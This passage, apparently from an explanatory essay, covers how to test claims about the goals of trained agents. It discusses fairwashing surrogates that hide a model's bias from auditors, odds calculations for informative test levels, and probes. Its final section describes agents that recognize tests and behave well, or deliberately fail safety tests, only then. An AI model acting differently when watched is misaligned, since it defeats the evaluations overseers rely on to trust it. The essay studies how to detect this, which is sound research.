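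$$(1-\beta) \times \text{disagreement} + \beta \times \text{unfairness} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where raising $\beta$ gives more weight to appearing fair, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for longer lists. Unfairness is the difference between the shares of the two groups that receive a favorable prediction.

One test used a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with an unfairness of 0.13 between men and women. Among the surrogate rule lists that were at most half as unfair, the best agreed with the model for 90.8 percent of people and had an unfairness of 0.058. Gender was the second most important feature in the model and the least important in the surrogate. For a model that predicts reoffending, the chosen surrogate had an unfairness of 0.080, compared with the model's 0.17, and race fell from fifth to thirteenth in importance. This surrogate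 agreed with the model for only 74.8 percent of people, which might have made an auditor suspicious.

An auditor can't detect this trick by checking how often the surrogate agrees with the original model, even on new people. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise on four datasets in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*. Surrogates less than half as unfair as the original models still agreed with them for more than 92 percent of people on income, 96 percent on bank marketing, 81 percent on reoffending and 90 percent on credit default. Agreement was about as high for people whose data had not been used to fit the surrogates. Some surrogates also matched other models, including one that agreed with a neural network in 95 percent of cases and with three other kinds of model in 93 to 95 percent.

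Aïvodji and colleagues propose calculating the full range of unfairness among surrogates that reach a given level of agreement. The same check would help with claims about goals, where a researcher may choose a misleading surrogate unintentionally. A researcher who fits several trees to the coin agent and publishes the most sensible-looking one will probably pick a tree that tests the coin's position. If another tree agrees equally well without using the coin at all, the published tree is no evidence that the network uses the coin's position. Testing the original model is a better remedy. The 2019 experiments revealed the importance of gender and race by applying an auditing tool to the original models as well as to the surrogates.

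### Not knowing which situations to test

To meet this standard for a claim about goals, researchers need to consider only the situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behavior. They do not need to list every situation in which an agent might act differently, which nobody can do. They can start by identifying what always accompanied the reward in training. For the coin agent, that includes the coin, the wall and the direction of travel. Researchers can vary each of these separately, much as other researchers froze the opponent in Pong.

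Some levels are far more informative than others. Suppose the coin is usually on the agent's path, so a right-goer would pass it without picking it up only 60 percent of the time, and is hard enough to reach that a coin-seeker would miss it 40 percent of the time. If the agent is a right-goer, ten such levels would typically produce six passes and four pickups, which favor the right-goer explanation by $1.5^2$, or 2.25 to 1. If the rates were 90 and 10 percent, the typical result in ten levels would favor it by 43 million to 1. To find more informative levels, researchers could build a surrogate agent for each candidate goal, search for levels where the surrogates' predicted actions differ most, and then run the network on those levels. DreamTest's search for failures suggests that fairly rough predictions might be enough.

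A harder problem is that the right goal may not be on the list. The odds don't show this, but the probability of the result under each goal can. If the coin agent passes the coin five times in ten, the odds between the original two goals stay even. But that result has a probability of only about 0.15 percent under either goal, so the agent is probably doing something else, or the assumed rates are wrong.

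Internal evidence can add candidates to the list. Probes might show that the network tracks something the researchers had not considered, such as the distance to the nearest ledge, which they could then vary. Internal interventions also allow tests that would be hard to build in the game. For example, researchers could change the network's record of the coin's position while the screen stays the same. If the agent's path doesn't change, although the same intervention redirects agents known to seek coins, that counts against the coin being the goal. If the path does change, the direction of the change shows whether the agent is approaching or avoiding the coin.

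### Agents that act differently when tested

The other objection is that an agent might recognize a test and behave well only then. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goals could act as its designers want, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that serves those goals. This is unlikely for a small network that has played only one game, since it processes a level with a moved coin like any other screen and its training did not reward hiding anything. The possibility is more serious for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about how people test AI.

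Suppose an agent prefers to go right but acts like a coin-seeker whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the tests, it picks up the coin in 50 percent of all tests, compared with 90 percent for a real coin-seeker. Ten pickups in a row then favor the real coin-seeker by $1.8^{10}$, or about 357 to 1. If it recognizes 95 percent of tests, the same result favors the real coin-seeker by only about 1.6 to 1. If it recognizes all of them, no number of tests changes the odds. A surrogate does not help, because a decision tree fitted to the tests would copy the coin-seeking behavior.

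Researchers can make tests harder to recognize, or search records of ordinary use for cases where the coin was out of place. Internal evidence can also help because it doesn't rely only on the agent's behavior in tests. If a probe finds information in the network that separates tests from ordinary levels, researchers could erase that information and run the ten levels again. Suppose the agent now goes past the coin without collecting it, though it is still able to reach it, and erasing an equal amount of randomly chosen information has no such effect. Then its earlier pickups probably depended on recognizing the test. If the agent keeps collecting coins, that is only moderate evidence that the coin is its goal, because the network may recognize tests in a way the probe missed.
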